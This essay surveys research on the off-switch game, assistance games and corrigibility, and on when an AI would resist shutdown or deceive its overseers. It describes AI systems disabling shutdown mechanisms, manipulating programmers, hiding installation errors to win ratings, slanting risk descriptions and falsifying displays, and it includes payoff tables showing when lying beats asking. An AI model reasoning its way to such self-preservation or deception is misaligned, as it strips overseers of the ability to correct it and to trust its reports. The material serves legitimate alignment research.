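The check can fail if the robot's program contains a different mistake. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, imagines a robot that can't tell two actions apart and always performs the worse one when it chooses for itself. During the trial period, the human orders the better action every time, and the robot concludes that it predicts her orders perfectly. After the trial, it always performs the worse action, so if the better action was shutting down, it never shuts down.

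Carey's main example is a sign error. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and the human knows which value it has. In 10% of cases, a programmer has written a plus instead of a minus, so the robot values the bad outcome at +54. This robot takes the risky action even if she orders it to shut down, because nothing she does can teach it that the outcome is bad. The −50 outcome therefore happens in 5% of cases, which lowers the average by 2.5 points. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the human loses on average whatever strategy she uses.

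If the program forces the robot to obey shutdown orders, she can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys. She then earns 0.9 points on average. But if the faulty robot can reach its goal by a route where the shutdown button doesn't work, it will take that route.

Rewarding the robot for shutting down creates other problems. If the reward is large, even a properly working robot shuts itself down. If it only matches the reward the robot expects from continuing, the robot avoids the button whenever doing so brings even a small benefit. Carey instead recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can check separately from the rest of the program and that the robot has no incentive to remove. He thinks a CIRL robot could probably include one.

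None of this contradicts the off-switch theorem, which assumes that the robot considers the right set of possibilities. But people need an off switch most when the designers have made a mistake, and some mistakes also remove the robot's incentive to let people switch it off.

### What if the robot can learn without asking?

In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation, because a robot with another source might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide. Suppose the human errs 10% of the time, and asking her in the first example therefore yields 5. If the robot could disable the switch and consult records that were wrong only 5% of the time, it would expect 5.5. If the human were perfectly rational, the robot would gain nothing by doing this, since no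 information could yield more than 6.

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into a broader objection. It describes an AI that is unsure which of several utility functions is correct but believes that people act on the correct one. If they try to shut it down while it is pursuing one function, it concludes that that function is wrong.

Suppose an AI has narrowed down the correct utility function to two equally likely candidates. It could pursue a compromise worth 40 under either. People would achieve 60 if it shut down, so shutting down is better than compromising. But an AI that knew the correct function could achieve 100. Its best plan is therefore to avoid being shut down, study people until it knows which function is correct, and then pursue it. Once it has learned everything it can, it has no reason to defer to people, and if it foresees this, it has no reason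 to defer now.

Designers might try to prevent this by making the AI believe that it can't learn any more. Arbital argues that this would also remove its reason to defer. The AI defers because it thinks people's behaviour reflects the correct utility function, which means it can learn the function by watching them.

How much it matters if an AI ignores its off switch depends on what the AI ends up believing. If it learns what people want, ignoring the switch could leave them better off by their own standards. The danger is an AI that considers only wrong possibilities for what people want. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. If people tried to stop it, it could at most conclude that it had the colour wrong.

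So the objection leads back to the problem of a misspecified model, although a model can be misspecified without a programming error. To avoid this, designers would have to give the AI a range of possible values broad enough to include people's actual ones. A defender of the game can reply that an AI will have much to learn from people for a long time, and so a reason to keep consulting them, but it could consult them without letting them switch it off.

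### Listening without deferring

Neth (2025) makes this difference precise in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* with an example in which an AI assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90 points to her. Booking without asking yields 40 points on average, and asking first yields 40.5 if her answer is completely reliable.

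However, Alice might lie or deceive herself, or Rob might mishear her. If her answer is misleading with probability $\epsilon$, deferring to it yields $40.5-41\epsilon$, so Rob stops deferring once $\epsilon$ exceeds about 1.2%. In Russell's earlier version of the example, the range is −40 to 60. Rob is less confident there and stops deferring only once $\epsilon$ exceeds about 31%.

Suppose $\epsilon$ is 2% and Rob can hear Alice's answer before deciding whether to book. If she says no, Rob still puts the chance that she wants the hotel at 16%. It has much more to gain if she does than to lose if she doesn't, so booking is worth about 2.8 points on average, and Rob books it anyway.

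This result is consistent with a theorem in decision theory that free information never makes a decision worse on average. The theorem applies to someone who can choose any action after learning the information, including ignoring it, but Rob gives up that choice if it defers to Alice.

Rob estimates that Alice loses at most half a point if it doesn't ask, and perhaps Rob should overrule her if it has good reason to think she is mistaken. Neth replies that this is reassuring only if Rob's starting belief is reasonable. The game was supposed to help designers who can't write down people's preferences correctly, but writing down a correct starting belief about those preferences is probably just as hard. An AI with a bad starting belief might carry out a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange, because it is confident that people won't mind.

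Neth also doubts that every AI would value free information. The theorem assumes that an agent maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may refuse free information because it could be misleading. Exact updating is also too hard to compute in general, so a realistic AI can't be sure that it will always update this way. These points show that the guarantee can fail, but they don't show how often an AI would refuse to defer. Neth responds that misleading signals are common and that a single refusal could be catastrophic.

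### Does uncertainty still help?

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) partly defend the original idea in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. They object that the 2017 game-theoretic analysis treats a mistaken human as someone trying to get the worst outcome, and that its robot never learns the human's preferences. In their version, the robot learns from the human's past choices.

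In the off-switch game, a robot will provably defer to a human who sometimes makes mistakes only if it is uncertain about her utility, and even then it may not. In 1,000 simulations, a robot that relied on a single best estimate of her utility never deferred, while robots that represented their uncertainty sometimes did. If asking carries even a small penalty, a robot that is certain won't ask a perfectly rational human either, because it expects to learn nothing from her answer.

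Some apparent mistakes come from the way the robot asks. A traveller may find neither a cheap, slow journey nor a fast, expensive one better overall. If she has to choose, she may pick differently on different days. The robot then treats her as unreliable and has less reason to defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues therefore want to let people say they can't compare two options.

A more basic objection is that the game assumes the robot is already trying to maximize the human's utility. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that building such an AI is a difficult open problem, and proposes a way to make an AI accept shutdown whatever its goal is. Benavoli and colleagues cite an experiment in which existing language models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most models were more likely to resist when the instruction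 to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which is supposed to take precedence over a user's instructions.

Their own solution gives shutdown orders absolute priority, so that no reward for finishing a task can outweigh them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes Elliott Thornley's alternative, in which an AI has no preference between running for a shorter and a longer time. That design would not require the AI to be uncertain about its objective.

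## Why did deception by the robot fall outside these safety models?

Dragan had published a mathematical model of robot deception two years before she helped write the two safety models, but neither uses it. In the off-switch paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list deception among the complications that their simple game stands in for, along with many humans, many machines, communication and physical coercion. The CIRL paper doesn't discuss deception by the robot. It cites Dragan and Srinivasa on legible motion but not on deceptive motion, and the off-switch paper cites their work on neither topic.

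Hadfield-Menell and colleagues seem to have left deception out of the off-switch paper because they wanted the simplest model that would still give useful results. They left several complications for future work, such as making the human unsure what the robot plans to do. They expected their main lesson, that a robot should be uncertain how good its actions are, to hold in those cases too. So they did not treat deception as a separate problem, and they expected their result to hold despite it but did not test whether it would.

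In the informal description of the off-switch game, the human has had some chance to observe the robot and can make a "somewhat informed choice" about switching it off. The game itself is less realistic, because it assumes she knows exactly what the robot's action is worth. A footnote covers unequal knowledge of the world, but only the case where the robot lacks an important fact that the human has, and so might choose something she knows would be disastrous. Deception becomes possible in the opposite case, when the robot knows something that she doesn't.

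For CIRL, the best evidence is a later interview with Hadfield-Menell on AXRP (2021), a podcast about research on existential risk from AI, in which he called CIRL the "simplest base case" of an assistance game. He said the real problem involves several people, changing rewards and a lot of partial information.

### Nothing for the human to be wrong about

A robot can deceive someone only about things they don't already know. Each robot in the earlier experiments took advantage of something a person didn't know, but in the safety models the person knows all of these things.

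| What someone could be wrong about | Robot that used this | In the safety models |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's goal | The arm that first reached toward the wrong bottle | The robot's goal is to maximize her reward, and she knows this |
| How much the robot dislikes a task | The robot that brought one plate | The robot has no preferences apart from the shared reward |
| What the robot can do | The robot that hid whether it could reach the farther block | She knows the robot's options |
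| Where things are | The robot that hid from another robot | She sees the state of the world |
| What the robot will do next | The car that hid whether it would stop | In CIRL, the players agree on their strategies in advance. In the off-switch game, a robot that asks does what it proposed, "as promised" |

In CIRL, the human also knows the robot's starting belief about $\theta$ and sees all its evidence, so she can work out what it thinks she wants.

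The shared reward also removes the usual reason to deceive. The plate-carrying robot bluffed because this raised its own score and lowered its partner's. A robot rewarded only for its partner's score would have brought all four plates.

### Would a robot with the same goal ever lie?

Sharing someone's goal doesn't always remove the motive to deceive them. For example, a nurse may tell a frightened patient that an injection won't hurt so that he doesn't refuse a vaccine he needs.

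We can represent this in the off-switch game by adding one option. In the earlier example, the robot thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Suppose it can also describe the action falsely, in a way that always wins her approval. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't analyse this option, so the results below come from our extension of their game. The human's error rate is $e$.

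| Robot's choice | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Ask honestly | $6-10e$ |
| Ask with a false description | 2 |
| Act at once | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |

Lying to her is worth exactly as much to the robot as acting without asking her. After the lie, she approves the action whether it is good or bad, so the robot learns nothing from her answer about the action's value, which was the reason to ask. Asking honestly is better until her error rate passes 0.4. Above that rate, the robot would rather act without asking.

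This kind of deception therefore belongs in the paper's first category of robot actions, those that prevent the human from switching the robot off "by whatever means". The switch still works after the lie, but the human sees no reason to press it. The off-switch theorem then covers the lie too, so if the human is perfectly rational, the robot can't do better by lying this way than by asking honestly.

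In this version, a robot that has stopped trusting her judgment gains nothing by lying, since it can act at once. That changes if disabling the switch carries a penalty, one of the complications Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention. If the penalty is half a point, acting at once yields 1.5. A lie that works 90% of the time, and otherwise makes her press the switch, yields an average of $0.9\times2=1.8$, so the robot now prefers lying to disabling the switch. Engineers who make a switch harder to disable could therefore make deception more attractive, unless they also make the robot's descriptions easier to check.

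The threshold of 0.4 applies only to a lie that makes her answer worthless. A slanted description can leave most of the information in place. Take the overcautious person from the earlier example, who stops 95% of bad actions but also 30% of good ones. Asking her honestly yields 4. Suppose the robot plays down the risks, and she then stops 80% of bad actions and only 10% of good ones:

$$0.6\times0.9\times10-0.4\times0.2\times10=4.6$$

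The slanted description is better for her on average, although it gives her a false belief about the risks. This is true even though she makes the wrong decision only 20% of the time when the robot is honest, and acting without asking would yield only 2. I find this case more worrying than the outright lie, because a robot can have good reason to keep its off switch working and still have reason to mislead the person who controls it.

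In the off-switch paper's toddler example, a car that doesn't show the child its off switch is hiding something from her for her own good. Few people would object, but the same reasoning applies to any adult whose judgment the robot estimates to be poor enough.

The game also leaves out a reason for honesty. It has only one round, so the robot loses nothing if the human later discovers the lie. People who played the bottle-stealing game trusted the robot less after it tricked them, and a robot that needed the same person's cooperation again would have to consider this. That would discourage only lies the person is likely to discover.

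### Corrigibility and the rule against deception

A year before CIRL, *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) explicitly ruled out deception. It defines a corrigible AI as one that tolerates or assists its programmers' efforts to correct it. Such an AI must let the programmers alter it or turn it off, and not try to manipulate or deceive them. It should also repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and preserve the programmers' control over any new systems it builds.

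The off-switch paper borrows the word "corrigible" but drops the original condition about deception, describing corrigible agents only as those that allow people to switch them off. A robot that plays down the risks of its plan and then waits for an answer would be corrigible by this description but not by the original one.

Soares and colleagues were worried instead about an AI that maximizes a utility function $U$ that its programmers got wrong. If the AI learns that they intended $U^*$ and might replace $U$, it has a reason to make them believe that it already has the right goal, because the replacement would be a bad outcome judged by $U$. In an extreme case, it might pursue $U^*$ until it was too powerful for anyone to correct, and then start pursuing $U$. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a "treacherous turn". A CIRL robot that works as intended has no reason to deceive people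 in this way, because it has no separate $U$ to protect and acts on what it learns about what they want.

Soares and colleagues discuss deception at length, but their formal model treats it much as the off-switch game does. The model includes a "manipulative action" that carries a utility penalty for the AI and makes the programmers less likely to press the shutdown button. The mathematics is the same whether the AI deceives the programmers or physically blocks the button.

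For example, suppose running normally is worth 10 points to the AI and there is a 50% chance that the programmers press the button. The AI can lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%, but interfering either way makes running worth only 9 points. The table gives the AI's average score.

| Value of shutting down | AI doesn't interfere | AI makes a press less likely | AI makes a press more likely |
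|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.0 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

The AI manipulates the programmers to keep itself running if shutting down is worth too little, or to get itself shut down, perhaps by doing something harmful, if shutting down is worth too much. It does neither when shutting down and continuing to run are worth about the same.

The programmers in this model have a probability of pressing the button, but no beliefs. Dragan's deceptive robot arm planned around a person's beliefs, so in this respect it was more sophisticated than the models in either line of safety research.

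Soares and colleagues also considered penalizing an AI for deception, but thought this was generally a poor solution. An AI that still benefits from a false belief will look for unusual ways to create that belief without meeting the programmers' definition of deception. They compare the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They wanted an AI that never has an incentive to deceive.

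CIRL attempts something like this, since it changes the robot's goal and needs no separate rule against lying. But Soares and colleagues had already doubted that uncertainty about a utility function would be enough. They imagine programmers who tell an AI to maximize people's internal satisfaction, expecting to correct it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. The AI would have an incentive to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop the drugging by turning it off. Carey notes that the errors he studied in CIRL robots lead to similar difficulties.

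These errors also weaken the structural argument against deception. In Carey's sign-error example, the robot wants an outcome that would be disastrous for the human. The two no longer share a reward, and the robot would gain by persuading her that its risky action was safe. CIRL assumes that the robot's goal is the human's reward, so it can't show what happens when the designers fail to give the robot that goal.

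### Why might the authors have left it out?

Neither safety paper explains why it leaves out deception by the robot, so any account of the authors' motives is an inference. Hadfield-Menell said in an interview with AXRP that some of the motivation for CIRL could not have got through peer review in 2015. This suggests that the published reasons are incomplete, but it isn't evidence of a private concern about deception, because he was discussing the limits on how well people can communicate their goals.

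One likely reason is computational difficulty. CIRL is easier to solve than most games with hidden information because $\theta$ is the only secret. In the earlier example, the planner had to consider 300 combinations of world state and $\theta$. If the robot also had a private sensor with two possible readings, it could have seen any of 1,024 sequences of readings after ten steps, and the 300 combinations could become about 307,000. This is a good reason to start with a robot that has no secrets, but it doesn't explain the off-switch game well, because adding a false description there takes only one more line in a table.

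The researchers also thought of the robot as a helper. *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI* (Russell, 2017) describes a robot that aims to maximize a human's value function but doesn't know what that function is, so it has an incentive to ask questions first.

Dragan's 2017 synthesis is more revealing, because it describes the robotics and the safety research in the same notation. In its section on what people infer about robots, Dragan writes that a robot can choose actions to "guide these beliefs towards being as accurate as possible". If the robot's true reward parameters are $\theta_R^*$ and the person's belief after watching it is $b'_H$, the robot chooses

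$$\mathbf{u}_R^*=\arg\max_{\mathbf{u}_R} b'_H(\theta_R^*)$$

In all of her examples, the robot communicates honestly. An arm exaggerates its movement to show which bottle it is reaching for. A self-driving car shows people a situation in which it merges closely in front of another car, so that they learn it puts efficiency ahead of safety. The timing of an arm's movement shows how confident the robot is. If we replace $\theta_R^*$ with a false value, we can use the same formula to plan a deception, as Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa had already shown for a robot's goal. The synthesis doesn't mention this, and none of its 24 references is about deceptive motion.

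The missing references are weak evidence. Dragan cited two papers from her years at Carnegie Mellon, so she wasn't limiting herself to recent work. But she left out the 2013 paper that first defined legible motion, and that omission doesn't show she had lost interest in legibility. Her statement about accurate beliefs is better evidence, because in it she says what she wanted the robots to do.

The synthesis covers a car whose interests conflict with a driver's and robots that plan around people's beliefs, but it doesn't combine the two. Dragan came close. Her robots communicated because the researchers had added a term to their objectives that rewarded it, and she hoped to make communication emerge from a robot's pursuit of its own reward. But if the robot's reward conflicts with a person's, the same pursuit can lead it to mislead that person, as Losey and Sadigh's plate-carrying robot did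 two years later.

Finally, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought of misalignment as a problem of missing information. In the CIRL paper, they write that misalignment in AI comes "entirely" from the difference between what the human and the robot know. In the off-switch paper, they write that the human and the robot have no inherent conflict, and that problems arise because nobody can write a reward function that gives the right incentives in every situation. On this view, the robot mainly lacks information from people, and deceiving them would only make their answers less informative.

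Dragan still described alignment in similar terms when she announced that she was joining Google DeepMind to direct its work on AI safety and alignment. *Optimized Misalignment* (Dragan, 2023), her talk, places the reward function in a person's head, where the machine can't observe it and has to infer it from what the person does and says. She emphasizes the danger of a mistaken model of people, since even a small error in the wrong place can make the inferred reward catastrophically wrong. She also recalls that she didn't worry about objectives early in her robotics career, because the robots couldn't pick things up without hitting something. This may be why she treated the deceptive arm mainly as a planning problem, although she doesn't mention that work in the talk.

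I think this last explanation is the strongest, because both safety papers state the underlying view. It also explains why the researchers might not have noticed that deception was absent from their models. If a robot's only aim is to serve someone and its only problem is that it doesn't know what she wants, lying to her seems pointless.

### What the authors said later

Russell and Dragan later addressed deception directly, writing with Laidlaw and colleagues in 2025 that assistance games "remove incentives for deception" because an assistant's performance depends on the true reward and not on human feedback. They contrasted these games with the usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate the answers and a chatbot can earn a better rating by fooling them. An assistant that maximizes the true reward gains nothing from a rating it doesn't deserve. But their argument doesn't apply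 to the robot that plays down the risks for an overcautious person, because misleading her raises the true reward.

Russell had also co-written two papers that questioned how much the human in these games knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, call it a "major limitation" of the original game that the human knows everything the robot knows. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, note that earlier work on assistance games assumed that both players see the whole state of the world. Concerned about deceptive AI, they dropped this assumption and asked whether an assistant that shares a person's goals would ever have a reason to interfere with what that person sees.

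## What happens when the human sees less than the robot?

A coding assistant that has read a long program has information about it that its user lacks. If the assistant shares her goals, it might withhold some of this information because she will choose better without it, or even show her something false because that helps it serve her. An assistant trained to win her approval might instead hide a failure to make its work look better. These cases can look identical to the user, but she ends up better off in the first two, and each case has a different remedy.

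### An off-switch game with two partial views

In the original off-switch game, a robot never does worse by asking a rational human before it acts, because she knows what the action is worth. Garber and colleagues drop this assumption. In their version, the state of the world is random, and the human and the robot each observe something about it. The robot then has the same options as in the original game, which are to act, ask or switch itself off. Both receive the same payoff, which depends on the state and on whether the action goes ahead. Asking doesn't reduce the payoff, the human is perfectly rational, and both players know the rules and the probabilities.

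In the main example, a user wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant has some code for the job and knows whether it is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
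| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, she learns nothing about the code from its question. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she says no. On version 2.0, it is worth 2 on average, so she says yes. The team averages $(-1+5)/4=1$.

The assistant's best plan is to run legacy code without asking and ask only about modern code. She gives the same answers as before, and the team averages $(3-1+5)/4=1.75$. The gain comes from legacy code on version 1.0, which she would have stopped because she couldn't tell it from modern code that would crash her computer. Although she reasons perfectly, her veto would lose the team 3 points in that case, and the assistant avoids this loss by not asking her.

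The assistant would have no reason to do this if it could tell the human which code it had, because she would then allow only the two good combinations, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant loses nothing by always asking if it can pass on everything it has observed or if the human already knows everything it knows. Conversely, if the assistant knows everything relevant that the human knows, including what she wants, it never needs to ask her.

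### Why more information can mean less asking

Giving either player better information never lowers the payoff of the best joint plan, but it can make the assistant ask fewer questions. In a variant of the file example, the operating system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is type A or B.

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

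If the user can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant does best by always asking, and the team averages 1. If she can see the whole number, she starts saying no to 1.0 and yes to 1.1. Those answers are right for code B but wrong for code A, so the assistant asks her only about code B and runs code A without asking. The team's average rises to 1.33.

Making the assistant less informed can also backfire. In another example, an assistant offers to fix a programmer's bugs. It asks her unless there are many bugs, but if it can't tell "some" from "many", it asks only when there are few.

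A small amount of communication can have the same effect. In the next table, adapted from an example by Garber and colleagues, the assistant has one of three jobs in mind, the user is in one of four situations that only she can see, and all twelve combinations are equally likely. With the original payoffs, an assistant that always asks can do equally well, so the table uses different payoffs to break the tie.

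| User's situation | Job A | Job B | Job C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| 2 | −20 | 10 | −2 |
| 3 | −20 | −20 | 3 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Suppose the assistant can ask for permission but can't say which job it means. The human agrees only in situation 4, and the team averages 5. Doing job C without asking would lower the average to 4.92, so the assistant always asks.

Now suppose the assistant can add one of two code words to its question. Confusing jobs A and B would be a serious mistake, so it uses one word for each and does job C without asking, for an average of 6.58. If it also asked about job C, it would have to reuse a word, and the average would be 6.50. With a third word, it would go back to always asking and average 6.92. Garber and colleagues state that a single extra message can make an assistant switch from always asking to almost never asking.

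These results are theorems about the best joint plan in some games, and the researchers leave open how often such games arise in practice. They also warn that the shared payoff may not capture everything the human cares about. If she values being asked for its own sake, a plan that bypasses her and has a payoff of 1.75 may be worse for her than one with a payoff of 1.

### Looking good to someone who sees only the log

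Garber and colleagues' assistant maximizes the true payoff, but companies usually train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of outputs, a program learns a reward function that predicts their choices, and the chatbot learns to score well on it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes mathematically what this training teaches a system when people see only part of what it does. Two of the paper's co-authors, Dragan and Russell, had left deception out of their earlier safety models.

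Let $G$ be the true value of everything the system did, and $G_{\text{obs}}$ the value a person would expect from what she saw. The researchers prove that, with unlimited comparisons, standard training favours the policy with the highest average $G_{\text{obs}}$. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. A person can be wrong about the value in two directions:

$$E^+=\max(0,\;G_{\text{obs}}-G)\qquad\qquad E^-=\max(0,\;G-G_{\text{obs}})$$

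Lang and colleagues compare the policy that training favours with the truly best policy. They use the term deceptive inflation when the trained policy looks better than the best one and people overestimate it more on average. They use the term overjustification when people underestimate the trained policy less but its true value is lower. A doctoral student overjustifies if she spends a whole meeting proving that she worked hard last week and leaves no time to plan the next week.

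Suppose an assistant has installed a graphics driver, worth 1 point, and can try to install a second program called CUDA. The attempt has a 50% chance of success, which adds 10 points, but failure loses 5. The assistant can also suppress the error message if the installation fails, which subtracts another point because the user wants to know.

The evaluator sees only a log. If the log ends after the driver, she thinks the assistant is equally likely to have stopped there, for a total of 1, or to have hidden a failure, for a total of −5. She therefore values the short log at the average, −2.

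| Assistant's plan | True average value | How it looks to her |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Try, and show any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try, and hide any error | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Showing errors is better for the user, but training favours hiding them, even though the evaluator already suspects a hidden failure half the time. With these payoffs, training would favour honesty only if she were more than 83% sure that a short log meant a hidden failure.

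Too much suspicion causes the other problem. If CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing, the assistant should stop after the driver and earn 1 point. But an evaluator who is 90% sure that a short log means a hidden failure values that log at −4.4. An open attempt to install CUDA averages −2.5, so training favours trying an installation that will probably fail, because the attempt shows her that the assistant isn't hiding anything.

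Under the same assumption about observations, Lang and colleagues prove that if training favours a policy that isn't truly best over one that is, the favoured policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

Dragan's deceptive robot arm needed a model of its observer, but this assistant doesn't. Training rewards whatever leaves the evaluator with a good impression, so it can produce deception even if nothing in the assistant represents her beliefs. The incentive to deceive would disappear if she knew the assistant's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, which the researchers consider unrealistic. In that case, she would know that this assistant hides its failures, so she would value the short log at −5 and rate the plan at its true value of 3.

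A more practical remedy is to tell the learning program what the evaluator can see and how she interprets it. The researchers tried this in small experiments with simulated evaluators. Standard training chose a worse plan in all four settings. The corrected version found the best plan in three, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck.

The corrected version still hid errors in the 50% example. When CUDA installs successfully, the log looks the same whether or not the assistant would have suppressed an error. The evaluator's choices therefore can't show whether she values success equally in both cases, and more comparisons of the same sort would not help. The program may learn a reward function that overvalues success when errors would have been suppressed. The method also requires knowing the evaluator's beliefs, though the researchers prove that small mistakes about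 those beliefs do little harm when her choices leave no such ambiguity.

### When an aligned assistant hides something

Emmons and colleagues study an assistant that maximizes the user's true reward. In one example, it attempts another installation, with a 50% chance of success. The user then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it. With a log, she runs it only if the installation worked, and averages 0.5. The assistant therefore switches logging on, even though this will expose its failures.

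"Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games" defines observation interference as an action that gives the human less information than another action with the same effects on the world. It proves that an assistant never needs to interfere with a rational human's observations if the assistant knows nothing that she doesn't. An assistant with private knowledge can have a reason to interfere. Suppose a user is choosing among four versions of CUDA, and only one works with her other software. The assistant knows which one but can't tell her. If it shows her the full list, she picks the right version a quarter of the time. If it removes the other three from the list, she always picks the right one.

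This withholding helps her. The shortened list even gives her more information than the full one, provided she knows how the assistant made it. Emmons and colleagues prove that at least one of the best joint plans always avoids interference, if we judge interference by the assistant's whole policy instead of by each action. They write "interference" and not "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities. Real users seldom know the policy, and someone who takes the shortened list at face value will wrongly believe that the missing versions aren't available.

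The assistant no longer has a reason to hide anything if it can tell her which version works. The researchers prove this for a channel that can carry everything the assistant knows, with no penalty for using it. They still expect interference to matter in practice, because messages take time to read and people misunderstand them.

An aligned assistant can also have a reason to mislead. In another of their examples, a user is choosing between two computers for a job. Both use ordinary processors, but from different makers, and she slightly prefers one maker. She cares much more about whether a computer is built around ordinary processors or graphics chips, and the assistant will later have to make that choice for her. The assistant can change her display so that one of the two appears to be a graphics machine, and her choice then reveals which type she prefers.

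Suppose getting the right maker is worth 1 point to her, and getting the right type of machine later is worth 10. With an honest display, she gets the first point, but the assistant then has to guess the type, for an average of 6. With the false display, she gets her preferred maker only half the time, but the assistant learns which type she wants, for an average of 10.5.

Letting the assistant send her messages doesn't remove this incentive, because she also has to be able to tell the assistant what she wants. Emmons and colleagues prove that if she and the assistant can communicate freely, at least one of the best plans involves no interference and lets her take what she sees at face value. In theory she could also use her choice as a code, picking the left-hand computer to mean that she likes graphics machines, but she and the assistant would have to agree on this first.

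The assistant could just ask her, but the researchers point out that constant questions would be tiresome. With the numbers above, asking yields 11 points minus a penalty for the burden of answering, so the false display is better only if that penalty is more than half a point. An assistant that gave a high value to her time would mislead her more often.

People's mistakes are another reason to withhold information, even when neither player knows anything the other doesn't. Suppose a user must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A manual would tell her which setting is better and by how much, while a short summary would tell her only which is better.

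Suppose she is noisily rational with $\beta=1$. With the summary, she values the better setting at 4 and chooses it 98% of the time, for an average value of 3.93. With the manual, she chooses it 99.9% of the time if it is worth 7 but only 73% of the time if it is worth 1, for an average value of 3.86. The assistant does slightly better by giving her the summary.

Emmons and colleagues explain this intuitively by saying that a long manual is easier to misread, but their calculation doesn't include the manual's length. The summary helps because people in the noisily rational model are careless when little is at stake, and the summary hides how little is at stake. The theorem is about this model of human error, and someone who makes mistakes for other reasons might do better with the manual.

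They also ran a simulation in which a person chooses one of five products. Each product's value is the sum of one quality that she can see and one that the assistant may be able to see, and the assistant can hide products from her. One product might score 0.9 on the quality she sees and 0.1 on the other, for a total of 1.0, while another scores 0.6 and 0.8, for a total of 1.4. The first looks better to her, so hiding it would help her.

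In simulations of 30,000 rounds per setting, when the assistant had no private knowledge, hiding products only did harm. Hiding them became more useful as the assistant knew more. If the person chose almost at random, the best policy was to hide four of the five products, which meant the assistant made the choice while the person appeared to make it.

The researchers suggest that an assistant could tell users when it is hiding something and let them override that decision. This would work well for the list of CUDA versions, since a note that three incompatible versions are hidden makes the list more useful. But it would defeat the purpose of the false display, because the assistant learns nothing from it if the user knows that the graphics machine isn't real.

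### When the human sends the signals

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) keeps the private information on the human's side. In a signalling game, one player knows something and sends a message, and the other player acts on it. Here the human knows her own tastes, and her message is a set of past choices. In the paper's example, a robot wants to propose a new risotto recipe. It has seen her choose one recipe from each of several pairs with different amounts of butter, and it uses those choices to estimate how much she would like any other amount. It then cooks the new recipe, does nothing, or lets her decide.

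The model accounts for the source of the robot's uncertainty about the human, which the original off-switch game assumes. It also allows the human, but not the robot, to lie. The researchers prove that she has no reason to deceive the robot, because it uses whatever it learns to maximize her payoff. They note an exception when her choices are noisy. For example, someone who usually likes a buttery risotto but doesn't want one tonight might do best tonight by giving the robot a false impression of her tastes. The researchers expect honesty to be better over many meals but haven't proved it.

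The theorem doesn't cover deception by the robot, since the robot sends no message and has no private knowledge to conceal. Benavoli and colleagues added explicit shutdown orders to the model later in 2025, but the human was still the one with private information.

### A warning that nobody hears

*The Oversight Game* (2025) treats supervision as a scarce resource. An AI decides whether to act or ask, and a human decides whether to trust it or step in. That model doesn't include uncertainty about what the human wants. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) extends it so that the human privately knows her reward function and the AI privately knows how good its proposed action is.

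In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. The grab is worth 430 points to the operator if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is damaged. The robot's sensors show that the shelf is damaged, but the operator can't see this and thinks there is a 30% chance of damage, so she expects the grab to be worth $0.7\times430-0.3\times840=49$ points. If the robot asks and she draws no conclusion from being asked, she tells it to go ahead. Asking deducts 100 points, so the robot grabs the item without asking, and the load falls.

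If she understood that the robot asks only when something is wrong, she would stop it, and the team would lose 100 points instead of 840. The robot isn't sure that she cares about accidents this much, but with these numbers asking would then be worthwhile if the chance that she does is at least 12%. The robot's silence differs from the helpful withholding in Emmons and colleagues' examples because it leaves her worse off. It also differs from the hidden error message because the robot gains nothing from her ignorance. It stays silent because she wouldn't act on the warning.

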